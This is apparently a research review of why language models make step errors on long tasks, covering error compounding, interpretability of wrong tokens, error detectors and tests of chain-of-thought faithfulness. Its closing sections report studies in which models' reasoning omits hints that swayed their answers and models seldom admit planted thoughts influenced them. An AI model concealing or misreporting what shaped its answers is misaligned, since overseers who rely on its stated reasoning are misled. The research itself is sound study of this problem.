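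In that study, a Dutch broadcaster asked Copilot in late May 2025 who the pope was. Copilot replied that the current pope was Francis and that he had died on 21 April 2025, citing the same Wikipedia page for both statements. The model may have kept to what it learned in training despite the page, or misread the page, or the search may have supplied an old version of part of it. The journalists could see only the finished answer, so they couldn't tell which of these happened. To find out, a researcher would have to give the model the same page with and without the date of death and compare the answers.

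## Experiments on simple steps repeated over long tasks

A model can fail a long task by getting one trivial step wrong, even when it has every fact it needs and a complete method in its prompt. GPT-4 made such mistakes on JEEBench, for example expanding a square incorrectly.

### The horizon formula

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps right with probability pᵗ. To find the length of task it completes half the time, set pᵗ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

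t = ln 0.5 / ln p

If p is 0.99, this gives about 69 steps, and if p is 0.999, about 693. When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that tests of short tasks can hide progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on such a test.

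Like the earlier estimate for a 200-step problem, the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show that accuracy often does not stay constant.

### A running sum

The main task requires no planning and no recall. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It must reply with only the total, without writing out any reasoning first. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

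Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly over many turns when each task was given on its own. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty therefore seems to be keeping a value up to date while doing something else. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though the smaller ones had the knowledge the task required.

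### Errors that lead to more errors

The models also became less accurate on individual turns as a run went on. This could have happened because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

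Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but planted errors made them less accurate too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

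Turning on thinking removed this effect in Qwen3 models. At turn 100, they were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their training may have taught them to favor correct answers over likely continuations. Their thinking also didn't refer back to earlier answers, so wrong totals had little chance to affect later ones. Telling models to recheck their previous totals had mixed results, partly because they made new errors while rechecking.

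Thinking also let models do far more in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. With thinking, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula's assumptions, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps, although it may have made more and corrected some.

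### Measurements from 2026

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested which part of a long task fails first. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and report any code it had already seen. The count was never wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps), but the model made errors in recognising repeated codes about nine times as often after step 200 as before it.

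Some of the later repeats came 150 or 300 steps after the original, and the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones, so this rise doesn't show that it got worse at the same task. It missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often than before.

The count was also easy to disrupt. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to a single count in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning, because the model kept adding 1 correctly and only carried the error forward. A reminder of the true count before each record corrected the error within two steps.

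Pai and Xian (*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, 2026) argue that compounding errors are less of an obstacle than people assume. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns text into an unpredictable number, through a chain of 196 dependent calls to software tools. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. It got the right result in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer.

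This result is consistent with the formula if the model's accuracy per step was about 99.8%. At 99%, the formula predicts only 14% success. Another 71 runs gave no answer, though the researchers aborted some of them during development. The errors weren't purely random, since seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds (40 to 47 of 64).

Success also collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier thinking from its context. The Qwen3 thinking models had performed adequately without theirs, so how much it helps to keep earlier thinking seems to depend on the model or the task.

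Shortening the history more generally has had conflicting results. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when it could see only the most recent turns. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on tasks such as tracking several account balances, and found that success fell faster with a shortened history. In the running-sum task, the latest total contains everything the model needs from its earlier answers. Mittal suggests that in the other tasks, cutting the history removed earlier work that the models still relied on.

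Researchers also disagree about whether accuracy changes during realistic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant failure rate could explain how success falls with task length, but later concluded that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curves behind this conclusion can't establish whether the rate changes, because they combine tasks of different difficulty.

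For example, suppose a model gets 99% of steps right in half of its tasks and 90% in the other half. On average it completes 62.7% of 10-step tasks and 47.0% of 20-step tasks. If its accuracy per step were the same in every task, a model that completed 62.7% of 10-step tasks would complete only about 39.3% of 20-step tasks (0.627 squared). The model therefore seems to become more reliable as it goes on, even though its accuracy never changes within a task. Zhao proposes running each task several times to help separate the two explanations. Doing this with data from the evaluation group METR gave some evidence against a declining failure rate for five frontier models, but the result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

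### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, interpret models' failures on long puzzles as evidence of a limit on reasoning itself. One of their puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of disks.

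Three other findings support their interpretation better than the collapse itself does:

- As the puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models began to think less, even though they had plenty of room to think more.
- Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The models still failed at about the same size.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about 4 in a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. A model with 99% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time, so compounding alone can't easily explain this failure.

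Sinha and colleagues reply that the models know the plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves, and that they fail in carrying it out. On this view, it is unsurprising that the algorithm didn't help, because the models' problem was following it. The formula also predicts a sudden collapse, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
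|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks. If that means 95% success, it got about 99.8% of moves right. At that rate, its first error in a longer puzzle should typically come after about 400 moves, but with 8 disks it typically came around move 40. The model therefore seems to have become less reliable on each move as the puzzle got bigger, even early in the solution.

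In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objects to the tests. Some models stopped early, with a note in the output that this was to avoid a long answer. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people were impossible with the boat provided, yet models scored zero for not solving them. In preliminary tests, several models wrote a correct program for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves.

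Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers. They note that models also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which is solvable, and usually made their first error long before running out of space. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the output limits, and suggests that models may stop early because they misjudge those limits. But stopping early wouldn't explain an illegal move at step 40. The programs do show that models know the algorithm, though it is a standard textbook example they may have memorised, and writing it down doesn't require keeping track of the disks.

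*LEAD* (2026) tested the distinction more directly by separating errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the puzzle afterwards. For OpenAI's o4-mini, most Tower of Hanoi errors were wrong choices. In a puzzle where red and blue checkers swap places along a line, most errors came from updating the board, often in long rows of identical checkers. So neither explanation covers every puzzle. Choosing the wrong disk could also count as either kind of failure, since a model may know the algorithm but misapply it at that step.

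Under either explanation, more facts would probably not have helped, because the models already had all the rules and, in some tests, the algorithm. Checking individual steps is more promising. Researchers have since used voting on each move to help models complete more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error.

### Easy questions and consistency

The best models of late 2026 still make occasional mistakes on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the test can measure a model's consistency across variants as well as across repeated attempts.

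The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, their average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4% (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Some drop is inevitable when several answers all have to be right, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get all four of four independent questions right only 89% of the time.

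These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra thinking helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, perhaps because it can't recover a detail that the model misread in the picture. Most of the remaining errors on this test therefore differ in kind from GPT-4's algebra mistakes in 2023. The test uses single questions, so it can't measure how often today's models would make a mistake partway through a long derivation.

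## What happens inside the model when a step goes wrong

The text alone doesn't show why a model wrote a wrong name or digit, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes on the way to each token. In small open models, they have found that when the model writes a wrong token, the right one is often a strong runner-up, and that switching off a single component can reverse the result. They can also detect some faulty steps from these numbers, but with many false alarms.

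### Layers, attention heads and two tools

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, which appears in several of the studies below, has 28. Each layer has two kinds of components. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

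vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The logit lens takes a vector from an earlier layer and converts it to token scores the way the model does after its last layer. This shows which tokens rank highest at that point. Partway through GPT-2, for example, the vector for "Iron Man" gives "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The readout can miss or garble information because earlier layers may encode it differently from the last one.

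The other tool is to switch a component off by setting its output to zero. If the probability of a token then falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the component had a large influence on it. This doesn't show what the component computes, because other components may produce the token and only need this one in order to work.

Both tools require access to the model's weights, so most of this work uses open models, usually with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

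### How a model recalls a fact

In a simplified picture, which *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) sets out, attention heads move information between tokens and MLPs supply the facts. The standard account is more detailed and comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who studied GPT-2 and GPT-J. Given the text "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to produce "Apple". It does so in three steps:

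1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name.
2. Attention heads carry the relation, "is owned by", to the final position, where the model predicts the next token.
3. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to extract "Apple" from the information about Beats Music.

When Geva and colleagues blocked information from the subject's name to the final position in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking information from the other words at earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45%. They saw the extraction step in about 70% of predictions, so the account is incomplete even for these two models. They studied only questions that the models answered correctly. If the account is right, recall could fail because the early layers don't bring up the right fact or because the later heads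 select the wrong one.

The location of these steps depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) added noise to the subject's name, then restored one component at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In a second test, disrupting those attention layers made little difference, which seemed to contradict the first result. Choe and colleagues concluded that the disruption was too weak, and a stronger version supported the first result.

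In principle, a transformer can select the right fact either with an MLP or with attention heads and no MLP. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a network of each kind. Anyone who wants to check or edit a fact inside a model therefore has to find out first where that model handles it.

Recall and reasoning may also rely on partly different components, which would help explain how a model can recall a law and then misapply it. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, disabled the parts of Qwen2.5-7B that seemed specialised for recall. Accuracy fell by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the "reasoning" parts had roughly the opposite effect. But they used only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. Fartale and colleagues also conclude that reasoning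 happens in the deeper layers, although two of the three layers they consistently classed as reasoning layers are near the start.

### Right and wrong answers in competition

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked inside models as they made errors. They used seven tasks that could be lengthened without requiring new skills: tracking a coin through a series of flips, joining the last letters of a list of words, multiplying long numbers, adding and subtracting many numbers, counting objects in a description, and following each of two short programs. They tested four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini.

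In each task, most errors were of one or two types. In the coin task, the prompt lists events such as "Matthew doesn't flip" and "Ethan flips", and the model restates each one along with the state of the coin. With 50 events, Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 46% of the time, and 78.6% of its errors were wrong names, such as "Alexander" for "Matthew". The model had probably lost track of its position in the list. These errors weren't failures to recall training data, because the names were all in the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, 72% of errors came from miscopying the coin's final state into the conclusion.

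In multiplication, 96% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from using the wrong digit, such as skipping the 8 in 3589, or from adding the wrong number of zeros. It rarely got the individual products wrong. Like the results of the running-sum task, this suggests that keeping track of a procedure is harder for models than the operations themselves. These few types of error became more common as the tasks got longer, while other errors stayed about as common.

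Li and colleagues then compared ten right and ten wrong predictions at the positions where Qwen2.5-7B tended to write a wrong name. Certain attention heads in the later layers had a strong direct effect on which name the model wrote. Six of the ten strongest heads for right predictions were also among the ten strongest for wrong ones. When the model wrote a wrong name, two of these heads supported both the wrong name and the right one. On average, the wrong name ranked between second and third in their readouts, and the right name ranked about fourth.

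Heads in the earlier layers seem to determine whether the prediction is right. Every prediction needed some basic heads, but otherwise the heads that influenced right predictions were almost entirely different from those that influenced wrong ones. Switching off any one of four heads that influenced wrong predictions raised the probability of the right name by about 0.6 on average. In larger samples from two of the tasks, switching off one head corrected many errors and left most right predictions intact.

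The method partly guarantees this result. The researchers identified the "erroneous" heads by measuring how much the wrong token's probability fell when they were switched off, and when that probability falls, a close runner-up is likely to become more probable. Several of the heads are in the first layer, where they can affect everything that follows. The experiment therefore shows that these heads influence the errors, but not what they compute or why they have this effect.

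### Switching off the heads automatically

Li and colleagues turned this finding into a correction method that works while the model writes:

1. At each token, the software measures how uncertain the model is, using entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. It steps in if the entropy is above 0.3, roughly what a 91% to 9% split between two tokens would give.
2. A small separate model chooses three heads from a short list of candidates (eight for Qwen2.5-7B).
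3. The software repeats the prediction with each of the three switched off in turn, and takes a majority vote.

They also tested a version that was told exactly where the errors were. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks, in percent:

| Model | Unaided | Automatic correction | Correction with error positions known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
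| Phi-3-mini | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 82.1 | 86.1 |

Automatic correction improved Qwen2.5-7B's score by 6.8 points, about a third of the gain when the error positions were known. Much of the difficulty is therefore in detecting errors. The model was more uncertain when it was wrong, but its average entropy at errors was only 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the task. The software's threshold was 0.3, so it probably missed many errors. Even when every error position was known, the model failed 39% of the problems.

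A simpler method, banning the model's first choice and sampling another token, helped slightly on the coin task but made multiplication substantially worse. This may be because a false alarm with this method forces the model to replace a correct token, whereas switching off a head usually leaves correct predictions unchanged.

The gains were smaller on more natural problems. On a set of long school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 52.7% to 54.4%. The method also raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.1% to 64.5% on the seven tasks, and that of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 43.6% to 47.6% on three of them. Better training may also remove some of these errors. Qwen3-8B, a newer model about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, got 98.7% on the coin task without any correction.

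### Knowing two facts but failing to combine them

A test like WikiProfile can show that a model has learned two facts, but the model may still fail a question that needs both. Suppose someone asks which city the owner of Beats Music is based in. The model has to link Beats Music to Apple, and Apple to Cupertino. Apple, called the bridge entity, isn't mentioned in the question, and a model that answers immediately never writes it down.

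*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to combine facts they can recall separately, using questions that require two to four facts. For 2,508 of these questions, Llama 3 8B could answer a separate question about each fact, but it still got 1,294 (52%) of the combined questions wrong. Its error rate was 41% on questions with two facts and 59% on those with three or four. The older GPT-J had an overall error rate of 67%.

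*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) proposes an explanation. A model goes through its layers only once per token, so if "Apple" emerges in a late layer, the model may already have passed the layers that could supply facts about Apple. In support of this, copying the model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one improved its answers, presumably by giving it another chance to look up the second fact.

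This account assumes that the model works out the facts in order, starting with the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues tested the assumption with Patchscopes, a tool that copies a vector into a different prompt and has the model describe in words what the vector represents. In four-fact questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the question by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name only by layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

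Liu and colleagues suggest that the words of a question jointly activate likely answers in the early layers, before the model has worked out the intermediate facts. In the example, "city", "company" and "Beats Music" might together activate "Cupertino" directly. Later attention heads then select among the candidates. On this view, a model that knows all the facts can fail because its early layers activate the later facts too weakly or its later heads don't strengthen the right answer enough. The researchers found signs of both problems in the questions the models got wrong.

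The older explanation may still hold for simpler questions, because the inversion didn't appear in two-fact questions. The copying experiment doesn't show which account is right either, since Liu and colleagues consider its result consistent with theirs. It is also unclear how much the early signal matters. Disrupting early activity at the end of the question strongly affected GPT-J's answers, but had a much weaker effect on those of Llama 3 8B, the better model.

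Both accounts help explain why a chain of thought is useful. In the sliding-block problem, a model that writes the friction force immediately has to work out the normal force and apply the friction law internally. If it first writes "normal force = 20 N", that value is available from the first layer when it predicts the next token.

### Mistakes that are visible before the first step

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1, looked for signs of mistakes in a model's internal state before it started writing a solution. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on problems in which some quantities depend on others. For example, a simple problem might define X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and ask for Y. A good solution computes X and then Y, but not E. They generated the problems with a program, so they knew exactly which quantities each solution needed.

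They then kept the model's weights fixed and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's vectors which quantities the answer needed. Before the model had written any of the solution, the probe's accuracy was at least 94% on problems like those in training, including longer ones, and about 90 to 98% when the researchers changed which quantity the question asked for.

On the changed questions, the models sometimes computed quantities they didn't need. In 51 to 84% of these cases, depending on the type of problem, the probe had already classified the quantity as necessary. The mistake therefore seems to have been in the model's plan rather than just an unlucky choice of token. These mistakes were harmless, however, because they only added steps to otherwise correct solutions.

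Wrong answers often began when the model tried to compute a quantity before it had all the values it needed. The probe correctly classified these quantities as "not ready" in only about 57 to 77% of cases, although it was about 99% accurate over all quantities. From the misses, Ye and colleagues conclude that the model erred because its internal state wrongly marked the quantity as ready. In Part 2.2 of the series, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) focus on the successes in the same results, and argue that in about 60% of cases the model's state registers the mistake as soon as it has named the quantity. By then the name is part of the text, and the model can't delete it.

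Ye and colleagues used this signal to let the model try again. When the probe detected a mistake, the software deleted the sentence and had the model write a new one, up to ten times per solution. This improved accuracy more than beam search, a standard method that keeps several likely continuations at once. The setting was very favorable because every sentence had the same form and the models had trained on nothing else. The researchers don't claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4.

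### Looking up evidence when a step seems wrong

*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to real exam questions. Its detector, PULSE, reads the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B after each reasoning step. It averages the vectors of the step's tokens at each layer, then measures how far the average moves and how much it changes direction from one layer to the next. In steps with factual errors, these movements were more erratic in the middle and later layers.

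One example question is about the pattern of blood flow in the leg veins. The model's first four steps are sound, but the fifth describes the flow as triphasic, which is typical of arteries. The correct answer is monophasic. The sixth step then adds a made-up mechanism to explain the triphasic flow. PULSE is meant to flag steps like these, which make false claims themselves. A step that only draws a valid conclusion from an earlier false claim doesn't count as an error.

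Given one faulty and one sound step picked at random, PULSE rates the faulty one as more suspicious about 75% of the time on medical questions, where chance would be 50%. Measures based on the model's confidence in its tokens do so only 53 to 63% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B, PULSE caught 86% of the faulty steps, but half of the steps it flagged were sound. An earlier probe, ReProbe, was nearly as accurate on these questions.

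When PULSE flags a step, the system searches a collection of medical facts and has the model rewrite the step with the results in its prompt. The table gives averages over four sets of medical and biology questions:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Searches per question | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.3% | 0 | 57.4% | 0 |
| Search at every step | 69.3% | 5.1 | 70.0% | 7.7 |
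| Search when PULSE flags a step | 70.0% | 2.7 | 68.9% | 2.2 |

PULSE was about as accurate as searching at every step, with 72% fewer searches for Llama 3.1 8B and 46% fewer for Qwen2.5-7B.

These gains probably overstate what the system could do in practice, because the collection was unusually well suited to the questions. GPT-5.1 wrote it with access to each question, the correct answer and the model's own reasoning. Zhao and colleagues removed statements that gave away answers, but the remaining statements still covered the facts the model needed.

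Searching the collection also accounts for more of the improvement than the timing of the searches does. On questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.3% without searching and 58.8% with PULSE. When the system searched about as often but after randomly chosen steps, it scored 55.3%. Random searches produced 5 of the 8.5 points gained, and choosing the steps with PULSE added the other 3.5.

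The results were much weaker with public sources. On 500 of the *JAMA* questions, searching a collection of medical textbooks lowered accuracy from 51.4% to 47.6%, perhaps because related but irrelevant passages misled the model, as the distracting papers did in DeR². On another set of 600 questions, PULSE searched StatPearls, a medical reference work, about once per question and raised accuracy from 61.7% to 63.5%. That is only 11 more right answers, which could be due to chance.

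## Tests of whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can give the right answer after writing wrong steps, and even correct steps may play no part in producing the answer. Researchers test for both by changing the steps or the question and checking whether the answer changes. Models seem to depend heavily on written steps when a problem is too hard to answer directly, and much less when it is easy. A method that corrects false steps should therefore help most on hard problems.

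### Cutting and altering the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full reasoning, the later sentences probably didn't matter. In a second test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest.

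In one algebra question, 30% of Huhulians, a made-up people, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6% instead. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%, which shows that its answer depended on the altered line.

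The table gives results for four of the eight sets, in percent. The last two columns show roughly how many answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or added a mistake:

| Questions | Right without steps | Right with steps | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
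| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

The steps affected the model's answers most where it did badly without them. On the logic questions, however, they changed many answers without making more of them right, so a model can depend on its steps even when they barely improve its accuracy.

More capable models depended less on their steps. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the steps also mattered less for larger models and for easier sums.

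Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model as many tokens to compute with but no content, and accuracy didn't improve. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy. So where the steps helped, their content seems to be the reason.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, altered steps for 13 newer models. They gave each model school word problems from GSM8K, along with the first few steps of a solution. They then compared its accuracy when the steps were correct with its accuracy when they had changed one. Some changes made an equation false, such as 9 × 4 = 15. Others gave a correct value in a different unit. Each comparison used 100 problems, and the table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the change for six of the models:

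| Model | False equation | Different unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 → 98 | 99 → 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 |

In one problem, the supplied steps gave 42 + 14 = 54 buttons, and the model had to halve the total. GPT-4o mini answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the steps gave 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and also used 33, but it never identified the faulty line.

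The changes of unit are directly relevant to the 2023 question because the altered lines are true. One problem asks how many minutes David needs to wash some windows. The supplied steps gave the time as 9,600 seconds, which is correct, and GPT-4o mini answered 9,600 instead of 160. A filter for false statements would not have removed the line that led to this error. Some other questions didn't specify a unit, though, so some answers marked wrong may have been acceptable.

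A false line can also lead to a wrong answer when the model doesn't build on it. In a problem about someone who does 5 more squats each day, Aravindan and Kejriwal left the correct working in place and added that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use the 4, but it treated the daily increase as itself growing by 5 and answered 60 instead of 45.

The supplied steps came from the benchmark's solutions, so this experiment measures how much models rely on steps they didn't write. They may use their own steps differently. With 100 problems per test, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

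How well a model recovers from a faulty solution depends on whether it could have solved the problem on its own. Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025), in *Exposing the Achilles' Heel*, gave models solutions that were mostly faulty and asked them to correct any mistakes. GPT-4o reached the right answer 98% of the time on GSM8K but only 38% of the time on 38 JEEBench problems. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reached 86% on the same JEEBench problems. But o1 was hardly better than GPT-4o at judging whether the supplied solution was correct (0.80 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect), so it probably solved many of the problems from scratch instead of repairing the solution.

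### When a wrong line does no harm

In the earlier block example, the model writes 10 − 4 = 5 but still answers 3. Changing the 5 to 6 would correct the written step but not change the answer.

This kind of silent correction was common when Phan and colleagues planted errors in models' thinking, but its frequency varied between models. The DeepSeek-R1 models often gave the right answer while leaving the error in place, and openly corrected it in under 6% of the GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B recovered openly in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases and silently in 20.1%. On harder mathematics problems, it recovered openly in 81.9% of cases and silently in 10.8%. Memorised answers can't fully explain the recoveries, because models also recovered on new, private problems that the researchers wrote in the style of GSM8K.

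The same test works on a correct line. If a model writes "10 − 4 = 6, so the acceleration is 3", a researcher can change the 6 to a 5 and have the model continue from there. If it now answers 2.5, it used the written value. If it still answers 3, it didn't depend on that value, and it may have computed the answer before writing the line.

But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the 6 the first time. It may have used the 6 when the line was right, and gone back to the question only because the 5 looked wrong. Such a test can show that the model has another way to reach the answer, but not that it normally uses it.

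### Planting a hint

Altering a written step tests whether the model uses that step, but it can't reveal influences the model never wrote down. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues looked for such influences by adding cues to prompts, such as a supposed expert's suggestion, to push models towards a particular answer. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the cues, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

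In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

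The rate also depends on whether one reads the model's thinking or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two for open models in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the result. The hint was mentioned in the thinking but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in only 11.8%. The study identified mentions by keyword, so they include cases where the model mentioned the hint without admitting that it had followed it.

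Hint tests may be less useful for newer models, because they can check whether a model discloses a hint only when the model uses it. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted the influence in the models' thinking instead of the question. The inserted thoughts reliably changed the models' answers. When asked about the change, the models rarely mentioned those thoughts, even when the thoughts were obviously responsible. Asking a model afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out whether its thinking affected its answer.

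### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A few sentences can't report everything that influenced a computation spread over billions of weights. The written reasoning may therefore leave out the hint and still describe steps the model used.

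They tested three small models, and in at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60% of the time. The hint may have led the model to argue for an option, and that argument may have led it to choose the option. If so, the written steps help produce the answer even though they don't mention the hint.

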